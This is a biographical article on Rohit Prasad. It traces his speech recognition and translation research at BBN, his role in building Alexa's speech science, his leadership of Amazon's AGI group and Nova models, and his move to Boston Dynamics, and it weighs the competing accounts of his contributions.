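# Rohit Prasad: from speech research at BBN to Alexa, Amazon's AGI group and Boston Dynamics

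## How did Rohit Prasad become a speech scientist, and what did he build at BBN?

Rohit Prasad is an electrical engineer from Ranchi, in eastern India. He spent nearly 14 years at BBN Technologies, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he worked on speech recognition. In 2013 he moved to Amazon, where he led the science behind the voice assistant Alexa. He also led Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) group from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Goldman's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025). The Pioneer's *Indian-origin AI executive Rohit Prasad named Boston Dynamics CEO* (2026) reports that he has been chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics since 7 October 2026.

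A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it converse and write. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary and Amazon also gave the name to a group. Large language models did not exist when Prasad entered the field, but the speech recognisers he worked on at BBN contained a small, early kind of language model.

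### From Ranchi to Illinois

Two generations of Prasad's family had gone into mechanical engineering, and he told his father that he did not want to be the third. He preferred computer science or electronics, partly because of *Star Trek*, which made talking to machines easy to imagine, he recalled on a campus visit in November 2018 for Illinois Tech Magazine's *Alexa, Challenge Me*. Of the several engineering colleges that made him offers, he chose Birla Institute of Technology because it was close to home. He finished his degree there in electronics and communication engineering in 1997, according to Asian Voice's *Indian engineer Rohit Prasad is the brain behind Alexa* (2018).

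While choosing a graduate school, Prasad read about the work of Geoffrey Chan, then on the faculty of the Illinois Institute of Technology. He telephoned Chan from Ranchi and decided to enrol. Chan worked on speech compression, and Prasad's master's research was on compression at low bit rates for wireless use. Such compression represents a voice in as few bits per second as possible while keeping it intelligible, so that a low-capacity network can carry the call. It requires a good model of how speech sounds, but does not involve identifying the words.

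Prasad earned his master's degree in 1999 and left the field because he thought it was nearly finished. He told Illinois Tech Magazine that the technology "had already become good" and that he wanted something less mature, with enough hard problems to last twenty years. He gave that explanation almost two decades later, as head scientist of Alexa, so it may make the decision sound simpler than it was. He also told Illinois Tech that his graduate adviser taught him to prove an algorithm with sound methods and to ask whether it works in a real setting.

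Zee News' *Meet Rohit Prasad, the man from Ranchi whose brainchild is Amazon's Alexa* also lists an executive MBA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but this is doubtful. The article places the course straight after his 1999 master's but also has him starting at BBN in July 1999, and executive MBAs are normally for experienced managers. Neither Illinois Tech Magazine nor Asian Voice mentions one.

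### BBN and its paymaster

BBN was one of the founding sites of ARPANET, the predecessor of the internet, and a leading centre for speech recognition. It became part of the defence company Raytheon in 2009, according to TraderPlanet. DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funded much of BBN's language research. The agency set a goal, funded several rival teams and had an outside body, usually the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), test their systems every year or so on data the teams had not seen. Craig Schlenoff, who led one series of these tests, says in NIST's *Evaluations Aim to Advance Translation Technology* that the results helped DARPA decide which technologies were most promising.

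Prasad joined BBN as a staff scientist and rose to deputy manager and senior director of the speech, language and multimedia unit. As deputy manager he led researchers, developers and program managers on large government and commercial projects, so much of the work described below was done by teams, with Prasad as one of the named contributors.

### Speech recognition and the telephone

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into written words. The software cuts the recording into short frames, typically about a hundred a second, and reduces each one to a few dozen numbers that describe its sound. An acoustic model then estimates how probable those numbers would be if the speaker had said a given word. BBN's recogniser, Byblos, used hidden Markov models for this. These models represent each speech sound, or phone, as a short chain of states, each with its own statistical description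 of the sound it tends to produce. The states are "hidden" because the software receives only the sound and must infer the states from it. A pronunciation dictionary gives the sequence of phones in each word.

The other half of the estimate comes from a language model. Byblos used n-gram models, which are tables of how often short runs of words occur in a large body of text. After "show me", "your" is far more likely than "yore", although the two sound alike. For a recording *A*, the recogniser looks for the word sequence *W* that makes P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*) as large as possible. The acoustic model gives the first factor and the n-gram model gives the second. There are too many possible sequences to try them all, so Byblos made a quick pass with rough models to narrow the field and a second pass with finer ones. A large language model also predicts what comes next, but it uses a neural network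 and can draw on thousands of earlier words, while a table of three-word runs uses only the previous two.

Researchers score the output by its word error rate. They count the wrong words (*S*), the missing words (*D*) and the added words (*I*), and divide by the number of words actually spoken (*N*):

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Prasad's group had a clear success in EARS, a DARPA program for transcribing broadcasts and telephone calls. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) describes a recogniser that BBN built with LIMSI, a French laboratory. Its word error rate on the program's progress test was 13.5%, down from 17.5% for the two laboratories' 2003 system. It was also much faster. The 2003 system, which had no time limit, took 480 hours of computing for each hour of speech. The 2004 system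 took 18.3 hours, within the new limit of less than 20.

Part of the gain came from chaining the two laboratories' models. On a development set, BBN's fastest model produced a transcript with an error rate of 18.0%. LIMSI used that transcript to adapt its own model to the speakers and reached 15.5%, and BBN then adapted another model to LIMSI's output and reached 14.4%. After further rounds, a word-by-word vote among five outputs lowered the error rate to 13.4%. About 1,930 hours of newly transcribed calls had also become available, and BBN had overseen the transcription of 1,750 of them. BBN credited the new calls with an improvement of 3.5 percentage points in its own recogniser, while none of its other listed changes brought more than half a point. LIMSI's half of the system already included a small neural-network language model, which learned from 27 million words and reduced the error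 rate by another 0.3 to 0.5 points.

Prasad is the first of the paper's thirteen authors. His role in BBN's work on documents is less clear. That work was part of MADCAT, a DARPA program for turning images of foreign text, such as road signs and handwritten notes, into English. BBN cut each line of writing into narrow vertical slices and decoded the sequence with hidden Markov models, much as if it were sound. Raytheon (2010) announced another $6.14 million from DARPA after BBN had met the milestones of the first two years. But BBN Technologies' *Portable Language-Independent Adaptive Translation from OCR* (2009) lists Prem Natarajan as the principal investigator, so the milestones are better evidence about the unit than about Prasad.

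### TransTalk

TransTalk, a portable translator for spoken conversation, best shows what the unit could do. BBN developed it under TRANSTAC, a DARPA program for two-way translators that soldiers could carry. American forces in Iraq already had devices that played recorded Arabic phrases, but these could not turn an Iraqi's answer into English.

Prasad was one of several leading authors on TransTalk, BBN's speech-to-speech translation system. *The BBN TransTalk Speech-to-Speech Translation System*, the fullest technical account, lists David Stallard first and Prasad second among nine authors. *BBN TransTalk* (Prasad, Natarajan and colleagues, 2013), a later journal article, lists Prasad first among thirteen and includes versions for Iraqi Arabic, Pashto, Dari, Farsi, Malay, Indonesian and Levantine Arabic.

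Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint wants to see a driver's papers. He holds down a button marked YOU on a hand microphone and says "Show me your ID." Byblos turns the sound into English text. The software then compares the text with a list of stock sentences, about 700 in the 2007 version, for which BBN had recorded a fluent Iraqi translation. If it finds a match, it plays the recording. Otherwise the text goes to the translation engine, and a speech synthesiser reads the result aloud in Arabic. For the driver's reply, the soldier holds down the other button, marked HIM, and the system follows the same steps from Arabic to English.

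The translation engine was statistical, so it learned from sentences that people had already translated instead of from handwritten grammar rules. A program worked out which words in each sentence pair probably corresponded, collected the matching phrases and counted how often each match occurred. To translate a new sentence, the engine combined known phrases in many ways and scored each candidate on how reliable its phrase pairs were and how probable the result was under an n-gram model of the target language. The method depends heavily on how many examples are available. BBN had about 110,000 sentence pairs for Pashto, while a system for broadcast news would typically have had several million.

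From 2007 DARPA required the translators to work without a screen, since a soldier on patrol has to watch his surroundings. This ruled out the obvious way to catch recognition errors, which was to display the recognised text. Instead, as Stallard, Choi and colleagues describe in *The BBN 2007 Displayless English/Iraqi Speech-to-Speech Translation System*, the device reads the recognised English back to the soldier before it speaks the Arabic. If the English is right, he does nothing and the translation follows; otherwise he presses YOU again, which stops everything, and repeats or rephrases the sentence. Asking "Did you say...?" each time would have been slower and more irritating. The read-back took about 3.0 seconds on average, but the translation engine used 1.2 seconds of that time to do its work, so the added delay was about 1.7 seconds.

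The read-back catches recognition errors but not translation errors. BBN re-examined 779 English utterances from a government test in June 2008. The recogniser's word error rate was only 6.2%, but a native Arabic speaker scored 17% of the translations below BBN's minimum for conveying the meaning. One remedy is to translate the Arabic back into English and play that to the soldier. Stallard reports a calculation of how well each kind of feedback would have separated good translations from bad. With the cutoffs set so that 8% of the accepted translations were bad, back-translation would have led the soldier to discard 14% of the good ones, and the plain read-back 17%. At most other settings the plain read-back did slightly better, and it remained the default. BBN judged a live comparison too expensive, so the calculation wasn't tested with real soldiers, who might have behaved differently.

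### Languages with little data

DARPA also wanted to be able to order a translator for a new language and have it within 90 days. BBN tested this with Farsi, for which it had about a fifth as much training data as for Iraqi Arabic. *Rapid Development of an English/Farsi Speech-to-Speech Translation System* (Kao, Saleem and colleagues, 2008), with Prasad as third author, describes how the team added to that data. Two people role-played conversations through the unfinished system while a bilingual speaker corrected its errors, which produced 1,800 sentence pairs aimed at known weaknesses. The team also picked 3,000 English sentences from the Iraqi collection and had them translated into Farsi. BBN reports that its system came first of four in NIST's July 2007 evaluation. Serious faults remained, and in translation from Farsi to English, missing words for key concepts accounted for about two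 fifths of the damage to meaning.

Pashto, one of the main languages of Afghanistan, posed a different problem because its pronunciation dictionary was hard to build. Pashto uses a form of the Arabic script, which usually leaves out short vowels. The Arabic letters *ktb*, for example, can stand for "book", "writer" or "he wrote". Few experts can write out pronunciations by hand for such languages, so most developers treated each letter as a sound, which took less work but was less accurate. In *Pashto speech recognition with limited pronunciation lexicon* (2010), Prasad, Tsakalidis and colleagues examined how much of the handwork they could avoid.

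Their main method learned spelling-to-sound rules from a small set of handmade pronunciations. An existing tool did this for English by matching letters to phones, but it allowed at most one phone per letter, which fails when the script omits vowels. The BBN team wrote a new matching procedure that allows several phones per letter. It starts from a rough estimate of how often each letter corresponds to each phone, finds the best match for every word, re-estimates the probabilities from those matches, and repeats the last two steps until the probabilities settle. A decision tree then learns which phones to expect from a letter and its neighbours.

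The team trained its recognisers on up to 34 hours of Pashto speech and tested them on another two hours. The word error rate was 53.2% with handmade pronunciations for only the 1,000 most common words. It fell to 45.7% when the learned rules supplied pronunciations for the other 9,000 or so. Making all 10,000 by hand gave a rate of 45.2%, only half a percentage point lower.

The drop from 53.2% overstates the method's benefit a little, because that recogniser could not output any word outside its 1,000 and had less speech to learn from. The letter-as-sound shortcut is a fairer comparison. It needed no handmade pronunciations and had an error rate of 47.3%. The new rules closed about three quarters of the gap between the shortcut and a full handmade dictionary, even though they got only 22% of unseen words exactly right when the team tested them after training on 1,000 words. Most of the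 errors were a single phone. The method did save labour, but the recogniser still made nearly one error for every two words spoken.

### How well did it work?

NIST tested the translators with people who might use them. *Performance Evaluation of Speech Translation Systems*, by Weiss, Schlenoff and colleagues, describes the July 2007 round, in which five teams competed. Marines who had served in Iraq acted out checkpoints and neighbourhood surveys with Iraqi Arabic speakers, and each pair had ten minutes to get a fixed set of facts across. Most of the Iraqis also knew English, so in the laboratory they wore headphones that played white noise whenever someone spoke English. Outdoors, the Marines carried the computers in backpacks and had a real car to search, with engine noise around them.

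Stallard tabulates BBN's results from four later rounds. The first measure is how many ideas users got across per ten minutes of live conversation. The second is the odds of transferring a single concept, such as "car" or "black", in recorded speech, calculated as successes divided by errors. The military users also filled in a questionnaire about each system.

| Round | Language and device | Live rate, from English | Live rate, into English | Odds, from English | Odds, into English |
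|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Iraqi Arabic, laptop | 22 | 28 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| June 2009 | Dari, small PC | 13 | 14 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| April 2010 | Pashto, smartphone | 19 | 30 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| August 2010 | Dari, smartphone | 15 | 25 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

With the questionnaire, that makes five rankings in each round. BBN came first on 17 of the 20 and second on the other three, which were both live rates in November 2008 and the odds from English into Dari in August 2010. The odds give a better idea of what using the device was like. In April 2010 the odds from Pashto into English were 3.0, meaning the device got three concepts right for every one wrong, or about three in four. From Dari into English that August they were 1.5, or about three in five, the best result of any system tested. The live scoring was more lenient, since judges counted only the best attempt when a speaker tried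 a sentence more than once.

These rankings are BBN's own claims. Weiss and colleagues could not publish detailed results of the July 2007 round because of restrictions on the data. They did find that the system tested first scored better when they retested it, after the role-players had had more practice, so the order of testing mattered. A narrow win in one round would therefore be weak evidence that a system was better, but luck is a less likely explanation for finishing first or second in four rounds across three languages.

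The smartphone version was one of Prasad's last projects at BBN. It ran on the phone without a server, so recognition, translation and speech synthesis for two languages all had to fit on the handset. John Makhoul, BBN's chief scientist and a prominent speech researcher, singled it out when Illinois Tech Magazine asked him about Prasad. He called Prasad technically excellent, with "a keen sense of what the customer wanted", and praised his record of getting projects done. Makhoul is a former colleague and was speaking to Prasad's old university, so praise was to be expected. But his remark about customers fits the two-button microphone, whose designers tried to make the system simple for soldiers to use.

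## What did he contribute to Alexa?

Prasad joined Amazon in April 2013 as director of machine learning on a secret project, a speaker that people could talk to from across a room. Amazon launched it on 6 November 2014 as the Echo, with Alexa as its voice assistant. Prasad led research on recognising and interpreting speech for Alexa from before the launch until mid-2023, and ran the whole assistant for the last eight months of that period.

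He became vice president and head scientist in 2016. Sherrif's *Meet Rohit Prasad, the Ranchi Engineer* and Stackforce's *Rohit Prasad*, apparently a copy of his CV, both give the month as May. The CV gives July 2021 as the date of his promotion to senior vice president. *Alexa Head Scientist Rohit Prasad Promoted to Lead Alexa Overall* (2022), from the trade site Voicebot, puts that promotion in 2016, probably by mistake, since the site still introduced him as a vice president in *Rohit Prasad Amazon VP and Head Scientist for Alexa AI* (2021). Amazon put him in charge of all of Alexa in November 2022, after two senior executives left that summer. He was the first AI scientist in the post and held it until he moved to the AGI group in July 2023.

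### From the wake word to the reply

When someone says "Alexa, play Despicable Me" to an Echo six metres away, the device starts sending sound to Amazon's data centres only after a small neural network on the device detects the wake word, "Alexa". The detector has to work all day amid household talk, including similar-sounding words such as "Alex" and "I like". It should also not respond to sentences such as "I love my Alexa". BBN's TransTalk avoided this problem by using push buttons. Prasad admitted on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019 that a podcast about Alexa might still set off listeners' devices.

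Automatic speech recognition then turns the rest of the request into text. From across a room, a voice is faint and mixed with its own echoes, music and other people's talk. Several microphones help, because the voice reaches each one at a slightly different moment. Software can align the signals and add them together, which strengthens sound from the speaker's direction relative to the rest. Even so, Prasad recalled five years after the product had succeeded, many speech researchers thought far-field speech recognition was unsolvable. By his account, at his first meeting with the ten-person speech team, eight people wanted to ask management for another problem, such as recognising customer-service calls, one was half optimistic, and he was the only real believer.

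The team had almost no recordings of people speaking from a distance, and no customers to supply them. Janet Slifka, a speech scientist who had joined Amazon in 2012, proposed a way to collect them, according to KUOW's *The Prime Effect*. Amazon rented homes and apartments, at first around Boston, and paid a stream of people to read scripts aloud while prototypes hidden under cloth recorded them. By 2014 the company had increased its speech data by a factor of 10,000.

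Prasad's team used the data to train neural networks, which were only beginning to show good results in speech recognition. The team spread the training over many graphics processors, so training time grew only in proportion to the amount of data. Prasad said the new data and the networks together cut the error rate to a fifth of its earlier level within six months, and that this convinced him the product would work. He gave no starting or finishing rate, so the result can't be compared with BBN's.

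The next step is natural language understanding, or working out what the speaker wants done. The software assigns the text to a domain, such as music, then to an intent, such as playing something, and fills in the details, which engineers call slots. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, use this same request as an example:

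Music | PlayMusicIntent | AlbumName: despicable me

In 2013 developers could do this well for one narrow subject, usually with handwritten grammar rules. Alexa launched with about 13 domains, including music and timers, and a request could belong to any of them. Prasad's team started with statistical models, then added exact rules to correct the models' mistakes. Another program had to match each name to a real item. If a customer asked for songs by "the Stones", it had to choose between the Rolling Stones and Stone Temple Pilots. Prasad wanted it to settle at least 90% of such cases without asking the customer.

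The software then passes the request to a service that can act on it, which Amazon calls a skill. Outside developers could build skills too, and by September 2018 they had built more than 50,000. For a long time customers had to remember a skill's name and say it. According to Amazon's report of a talk Prasad gave that month, the company was introducing a system that shortlisted likely skills and then used more detailed information to choose one. The choice could also depend on the device, so "Play Hunger Games" was more likely to start the film on an Echo with a screen and the audiobook on one without.

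Finally, a speech synthesiser reads out the reply. The usual method joined snippets of recorded speech, which sounded reasonably natural but could not produce whispers or changes of tone. Amazon later trained models on the speech of professional narrators instead. All these steps have to finish quickly enough not to keep the customer waiting too long. In an interview published by Amazon in early 2018, Prasad described a constant tension between accuracy and delay.

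The biography on the Institute of Design's *Rohit Prasad* page credits him with directing far-field speech recognition, natural language understanding and the Echo's underlying machine learning. It does not mention speech synthesis or the Echo's hardware and product design.

### The research program

Prasad has coauthored more than 100 scientific articles, according to The Boston Globe's *Rohit Prasad*, but much of the important work done under him at Amazon appeared without his name. He did coauthor both early papers on the Alexa Prize, a contest in which university teams built "social bots" to chat with people about popular subjects.

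*Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) describes the first contest, a $2.5 million competition that Amazon announced in September 2016. Amazon chose sixteen teams, and fifteen released a bot to the public. A customer who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of these bots without learning which university had built it. Amazon supplied the speech recognition and the voice, and the students built the software that turned the recognized words into a reply. Afterwards the customer rated, from one to five stars, how they felt about speaking with the bot again. The goal was a coherent, engaging 20-minute conversation rated at least four stars.

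The fifteen bots averaged 2.87 stars by the end of the 2017 semifinals, and their median conversation with customers lasted 1 minute 35 seconds. The three finalists improved from 2.77 to 3.45 stars over the whole contest. Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, report that the winner, from the University of Washington, averaged 3.17 stars and 10 minutes 22 seconds in the final. That time is not comparable with the customers' times because, as Prasad described the finals, a conversation ran until two of three judges thought it had stalled, while customers could leave as soon as they were bored.

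A reporter for MIT Technology Review (2017) tried half a dozen of the bots. One made an apt remark about the film *Hidden Figures*, and another asked him, "Can you collective bargaining?" Most teams relied on handwritten templates and on replies retrieved from collections of existing conversations, and made less use of neural networks that composed new sentences. Ram and colleagues found that work on the user's experience of the conversation took the least effort and brought the largest gains. In 2019, with the third contest under way, Prasad thought the 20-minute target was five to ten years away.

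A more practical project used customers' corrections. People often rephrase a request that has failed, so Amazon could learn from the second attempt without paying anyone to label recordings. Prasad promoted this "self-learning" in his 2018 talk, but he did not co-write the paper by Ponnusamy and three colleagues that explains a version Amazon put into service.

They took three months of anonymised requests from millions of customers and divided them into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between one request and the next. Each session became a path through a graph, whose points were interpretations like the one for "Despicable Me" above. If the customer said "stop" or gave up after an error message, the path ended in failure. Otherwise it ended in success. Mathematicians call this an absorbing Markov chain, because the next step depends only on the current point and no path leaves either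 end state. For an original request *s* and a possible replacement *t*, the model calculates:

score(*t*) = (expected visits to *t*, starting from *s*) × P(success directly after *t*)

The score for *t* is the probability that a session starting with *s* ends successfully on *t*. If the best score is higher than the chance that *s* succeeds immediately, the *t* with that score becomes a candidate to replace *s*.

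Suppose the recogniser transcribes a request as "play maj and dragons" in 100 sessions. Five customers accept the result, 55 give up, and 40 say "play imagine dragons", which works nine times in ten. The replacement scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with 0.05 for the original. The system would then replace the phrase for later customers without asking them, unless a separate check found that the replacement caused more problems than the original.

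In tests with live customers, the method cut the rate of faulty responses by more than 30%, and its successful changes outnumbered harmful ones by 11.8 to one. One weakness is that it counts silence as success, so a customer who puts up with the wrong song reinforces the error. Another is that once the system is running, customers' reactions depend on the replacement as well as on what they said. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), a later Amazon paper, proposes a way to track how each replacement performs and reports up to 31% fewer faulty responses.

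### Who created Alexa?

Asian Voice called Prasad "the brain behind Alexa" in 2018, and Sherrif used almost the same words. Lex Fridman introduced him as one of Alexa's original creators, and Fortune said in 2022 that he had worked on it "since the beginning".

The dates don't support this. The journalist Brad Stone told WBUR in 2021 that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, had the idea in late 2010 while he and his assistant, Greg Hart, were discussing Hart's next job. Hart became vice president for Alexa, Echo and speech in 2011, and development began that year. Four Amazon engineers filed the fundamental patent on 31 August 2012, seven months before Prasad arrived. Prasad told Fridman that the product "was already in conception" when he joined.

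Prasad did not lead the product side either. Toni Reid joined the still-secret project as a director in 2014, according to Marie Claire's *Meet the Women Behind Amazon's Alexa*, which gives her much of the credit for Alexa's popularity. According to *Echo and Alexa Are Two Years Old* (2016), he was head scientist and she was director of product when Fast Company interviewed them in 2016. By late 2018, Reid was vice president of Alexa experience and Echo devices, according to Segarra's *Amazon Wasn't Always Sure Alexa Would Become So Popular* (2018). Asian Voice also mentions her work on the consumer side and reports that Recode, a technology news site, gave the pair a joint place on its list of influential people for 2017. Bezos said that probably more than 1,000 people were working on Echo and Alexa.

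Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, described Prasad's role more modestly when announcing Prasad's departure in 2025. New India Abroad quotes him as saying that Prasad joined "during the early days of Alexa, to help us build" it. The evidence supports that wording. Prasad led the science that let the first Echo recognise and interpret speech, and he directed Alexa research for about a decade, but he did not conceive the product. His personal contribution to the success of far-field speech recognition is harder to measure, because Slifka's recordings were essential to it and the story of the sceptical meeting comes only from Prasad.

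Alexa reached a very large number of people. Amazon sold about five million devices in the first two years, according to KUOW, and Illinois Tech Magazine counts more than 100 million Alexa-enabled devices as of the 2018 holiday season. Boston University's *Rohit Prasad*, a biography from his time at Boston Dynamics, claims that Alexa is used in "hundreds of millions of households worldwide". The device and household figures are not directly comparable, because one household may own several devices and a device sold may go unused.

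### When ChatGPT appeared

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about three weeks after the news that Prasad would run all of Alexa. Amazon already had large language models of its own. *AlexaTM 20B* (Soltan, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) had described one that August with about 20 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Prasad is not among the paper's sixteen authors, though the last one listed, Prem Natarajan, had worked with him at BBN.

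AlexaTM stands for Alexa Teacher Model. In machine learning, a "teacher" is a large model that helps to train smaller, faster ones. AlexaTM had an encoder that processed the whole input and a decoder that generated the output. The encoder began as an earlier Amazon model with 10 billion parameters. For four fifths of the training, the team deleted 15% of a text in short runs and trained the model to reconstruct the text. For the rest, they trained it to continue a passage. Training took 120 days on 128 graphics processors and covered about a trillion tokens, or pieces of words, in 12 languages. The team converted much of the text to a spoken form, without capitals or punctuation, so that the model would suit voice requests.

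It did well for its size. Given one example of the task, it scored 28.5 for summarizing German news, measured by how many word pairs its summaries shared with a human summary. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 12.8. But PaLM scored higher at turning structured facts into sentences, 44.4 to 20.0, and Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that much larger models were also better at reasoning.

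So Amazon had the expertise to train such models, but AlexaTM 20B wasn't a rival to ChatGPT. OpenAI had used people's judgements of ChatGPT's answers to train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, while Soltan and colleagues adapted their model to separate tasks such as summarising. Alexa itself still worked by matching requests to known intents and skills, which suited switching on a light better than an open-ended discussion. Three years before ChatGPT, Prasad had said that a social bot was five to ten years from being able to talk aloud for 20 minutes on almost any subject. ChatGPT could do this in a typed conversation.

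## What did he do as Amazon's head of AGI, and what came after?

In July 2023, eight months after Prasad took charge of all of Alexa, Jassy chose him to lead a new central team, reporting directly to Jassy. Several parts of Amazon had already built large language models. In an email to staff, quoted in Voicebot's *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program* (2023), Jassy said he wanted to pool some of those resources in the new team to build the company's most ambitious models. The team became Amazon's AGI group, with Prasad as senior vice president and head scientist.

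Most of the group's staff came from Alexa. One former senior employee told The Information, a technology news site, that about 8,000 of the 10,000 people Prasad had managed at Alexa moved with him. In the summer of 2024 the group hired several leaders of Adept, a start-up working on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). Amazon also paid to license some of Adept's technology, according to *Time*'s profile of Prasad (2024). Even so, an organisation chart by The Information shows that eight of Prasad's ten direct reports in June 2025 had come from Alexa.

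Daniel Rausch, vice president for entertainment devices, took over Alexa's product and business side. The AGI group kept responsibility for the assistant's "digital brains", according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025). So Prasad had to build models that could compete with OpenAI's and get a language model to work inside Alexa.

### Rebuilding Alexa

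At an event in September 2023, Amazon's head of devices, David Limp, demonstrated a new Alexa. He said "Alexa, let's chat", the phrase that had once connected customers to the Alexa Prize bots. The assistant talked about his favourite football team in a livelier voice than usual and wrote a message reminding his friends to watch the next game. Amazon promised to release a free preview in the United States soon. Prasad called the new Alexa a "super agent" and told VentureBeat that its language model could work with "thousands and thousands" of devices and services.

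The feature never reached the general public. For *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*, Goldman (2024) interviewed more than a dozen former employees who had worked on AI for Alexa. One told her that the new version had failed Amazon's internal test for release. Amazon said it was still testing the feature with small groups of customers.

The old Alexa had a fixed list of intents and could only issue commands that developers had defined. A language model can make sense of "I can't see, turn it all on", but it responds by predicting text. Part of the difficulty was that, to switch on a lamp, the model has to name the right lamp and write a command in exactly the form that the lamp's software accepts. A former machine learning scientist told Goldman that the models were too inconsistent for this and sometimes made things up.

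Amazon also lacked suitable data. It had vast numbers of short commands, because customers had learned to talk to Alexa that way, but few real conversations. The team therefore generated artificial dialogues, which was difficult because people can express the same wish in many ways.

The way Amazon organised the work made things worse. Separate teams handled subjects such as home, music and shopping, and each wanted to fine-tune the shared model by training it further on examples of its own requests. Fine-tuning alters the parameters that store what the model learned before, so when the music team improved how the model handled songs, the model could become worse at controlling lights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A scientist on the home team said finding a balance across 12 subjects was "almost a lottery", and many months went by with little progress.

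### The critics and Amazon's reply

Goldman also obtained figures, most of them apparently from one research scientist who had worked on the model. The version in the 2023 demonstration had 100 billion parameters, and Amazon had trained it on 3 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 was smaller, with 70 billion parameters, but was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is 30 tokens per parameter for Amazon's model and more than 200 for Meta's. The AGI group had about a million examples for fine-tuning, only half of them high quality, while Meta had used 10 million.

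The scientist blamed Amazon's insistence on using its own data labellers, who were slow, and said most of the available processors were an older Nvidia model. News reports had described an Amazon project called Olympus with 2 trillion parameters. He called it "a joke" and said the largest model in progress had 470 billion.

A research scientist recalled that Alexa's leaders, including Prasad, pushed the team harder and harder after the demonstration and told it to "get some magic" out of the model. Another scientist, who did not name Prasad, said managers allowed between two days and a week for tasks that needed longer, and seemed to know nothing about language models.

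An Amazon spokeswoman called the former employees' details "dated". She said the company had hundreds of thousands of graphics processors and other AI chips, and denied that Alexa had lost priority to the cloud business. She also denied that privacy concerns had kept the Alexa team from using Anthropic's Claude model, but declined to provide evidence of how the new Alexa used it.

These answers are only partly convincing. Many of the sources had left Amazon within the previous six months, and the company's total number of chips does not show how many one team could use. But the sources were anonymous, some had left because they had lost faith in the project, and they may not have known what other parts of the company were doing.

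Prasad gave his own explanation to the Financial Times in January 2025, in an interview syndicated by The Irish Times as *Amazon races to transplant Alexa’s ‘brain’ with generative AI* (2025). He named three unsolved problems: hallucinations (invented answers), response speed and reliability. He said hallucinations had to be "close to zero" and that nobody in the industry had solved that yet. Alexa also had to call on hundreds of outside services, which received billions of requests a week, so every action had to be fast and cheap. At a billion requests a week, one bad answer in 10,000 would mean 100,000 bad answers a week.

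Prasad and his critics largely agree on the technical problems. Goldman notes that Apple had similar trouble modernising Siri, which suggests that any company with an old assistant would have found the change hard. But Prasad's explanation leaves out the slow labelling, the competing teams and the deadlines. Two other former employees told the Financial Times about disorganised code and engineers "spread too thin". Mihail Eric, a scientist who left Alexa in 2021, had publicly made similar complaints about bureaucracy and poor data, so some of these problems predated ChatGPT and went back to Prasad's years as head scientist.

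The delays continued, and in October 2024 Bloomberg reported that the upgrade had slipped to 2025, according to Tech.co. Amazon unveiled it as Alexa+ on 26 February 2025, about 17 months after the first demonstration, according to Fortune. Panos Panay, not Prasad, presented it.

The new assistant combines several models. Some interpret requests and write replies, while others check for inappropriate or invented answers. Amazon had to write software to translate between these models and the older systems. The Financial Times reported that the models included both Amazon's own Nova, developed by Prasad's group, and Claude, made by Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested $8 billion. In December 2025 Goldman reported that Claude was answering some Alexa+ queries.

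### The Nova models

Amazon announced its first Nova models in December 2024. Some could take in text, images and video, and others generated pictures or short videos. Prasad told the Financial Times that products such as Alexa had partly motivated the work, because they needed models with the right mix of speed, cost and reliability. He also wanted a variety of models to serve as "building blocks" for other applications. A larger model usually gives better answers but needs more computing for every word, so a business with millions of simple requests may be better off with a small one. Del Rey (2024) reports in *Amazon’s top AI exec says industry concerns* that Prasad described Bezos as "very involved" in Amazon's AI efforts.

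Nova 2 followed in December 2025 at re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon's cloud division. Amazon also launched Nova Forge, a service that lets businesses customise the models with their own data. Prasad called Nova Forge "a game changer" in an interview with GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site.

Amazon makes strong claims for Nova. In a memo written two weeks after the Nova 2 launch and published by Amazon, Jassy credited Prasad's group with twelve "state-of-the-art" foundation models and "industry-leading price-performance", and said tens of thousands of companies were using the models. The memo contains no prices or test scores to support these claims. Price-performance means quality for the money, so a cheap model can lead on that measure while giving worse answers than an expensive rival. The number of companies doesn't show how much they use the models or for what purpose.

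GeekWire was more reserved, describing Nova as competitive on industry benchmarks but saying that people generally saw Amazon as a "fast follower" behind OpenAI, Google and others. This describes Amazon's reputation rather than measured performance, but Amazon's use of Claude in its own assistant also suggests that it was behind. In late 2026, Nova is not among the strongest public models, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

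Boston University's biography says that Prasad "created and built" the Nova family. Jassy's phrase, "led the creation," is more accurate because such a large group did the work.

### Leaving Amazon

Jassy's memo, sent to staff on 17 December 2025, was mainly about a reorganisation. Peter DeSantis, who had been at Amazon for 27 years, would lead a new organisation combining the AGI group with Amazon's chip design and quantum computing teams. He had launched EC2, Amazon's service for renting out computing power, and led the purchase of the chip designer Annapurna Labs.

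Jassy argued that Amazon could gain by designing models, chips and cloud software to suit one another. For example, a team that knows which calculations its models perform most often can design a chip that does them efficiently. Pieter Abbeel, a specialist in robotics and reinforcement learning, would lead the research team that builds the base models. He had joined Amazon in 2024 with other founders of Covariant, a start-up that made AI models for robots, and would keep working with Amazon's robotics team.

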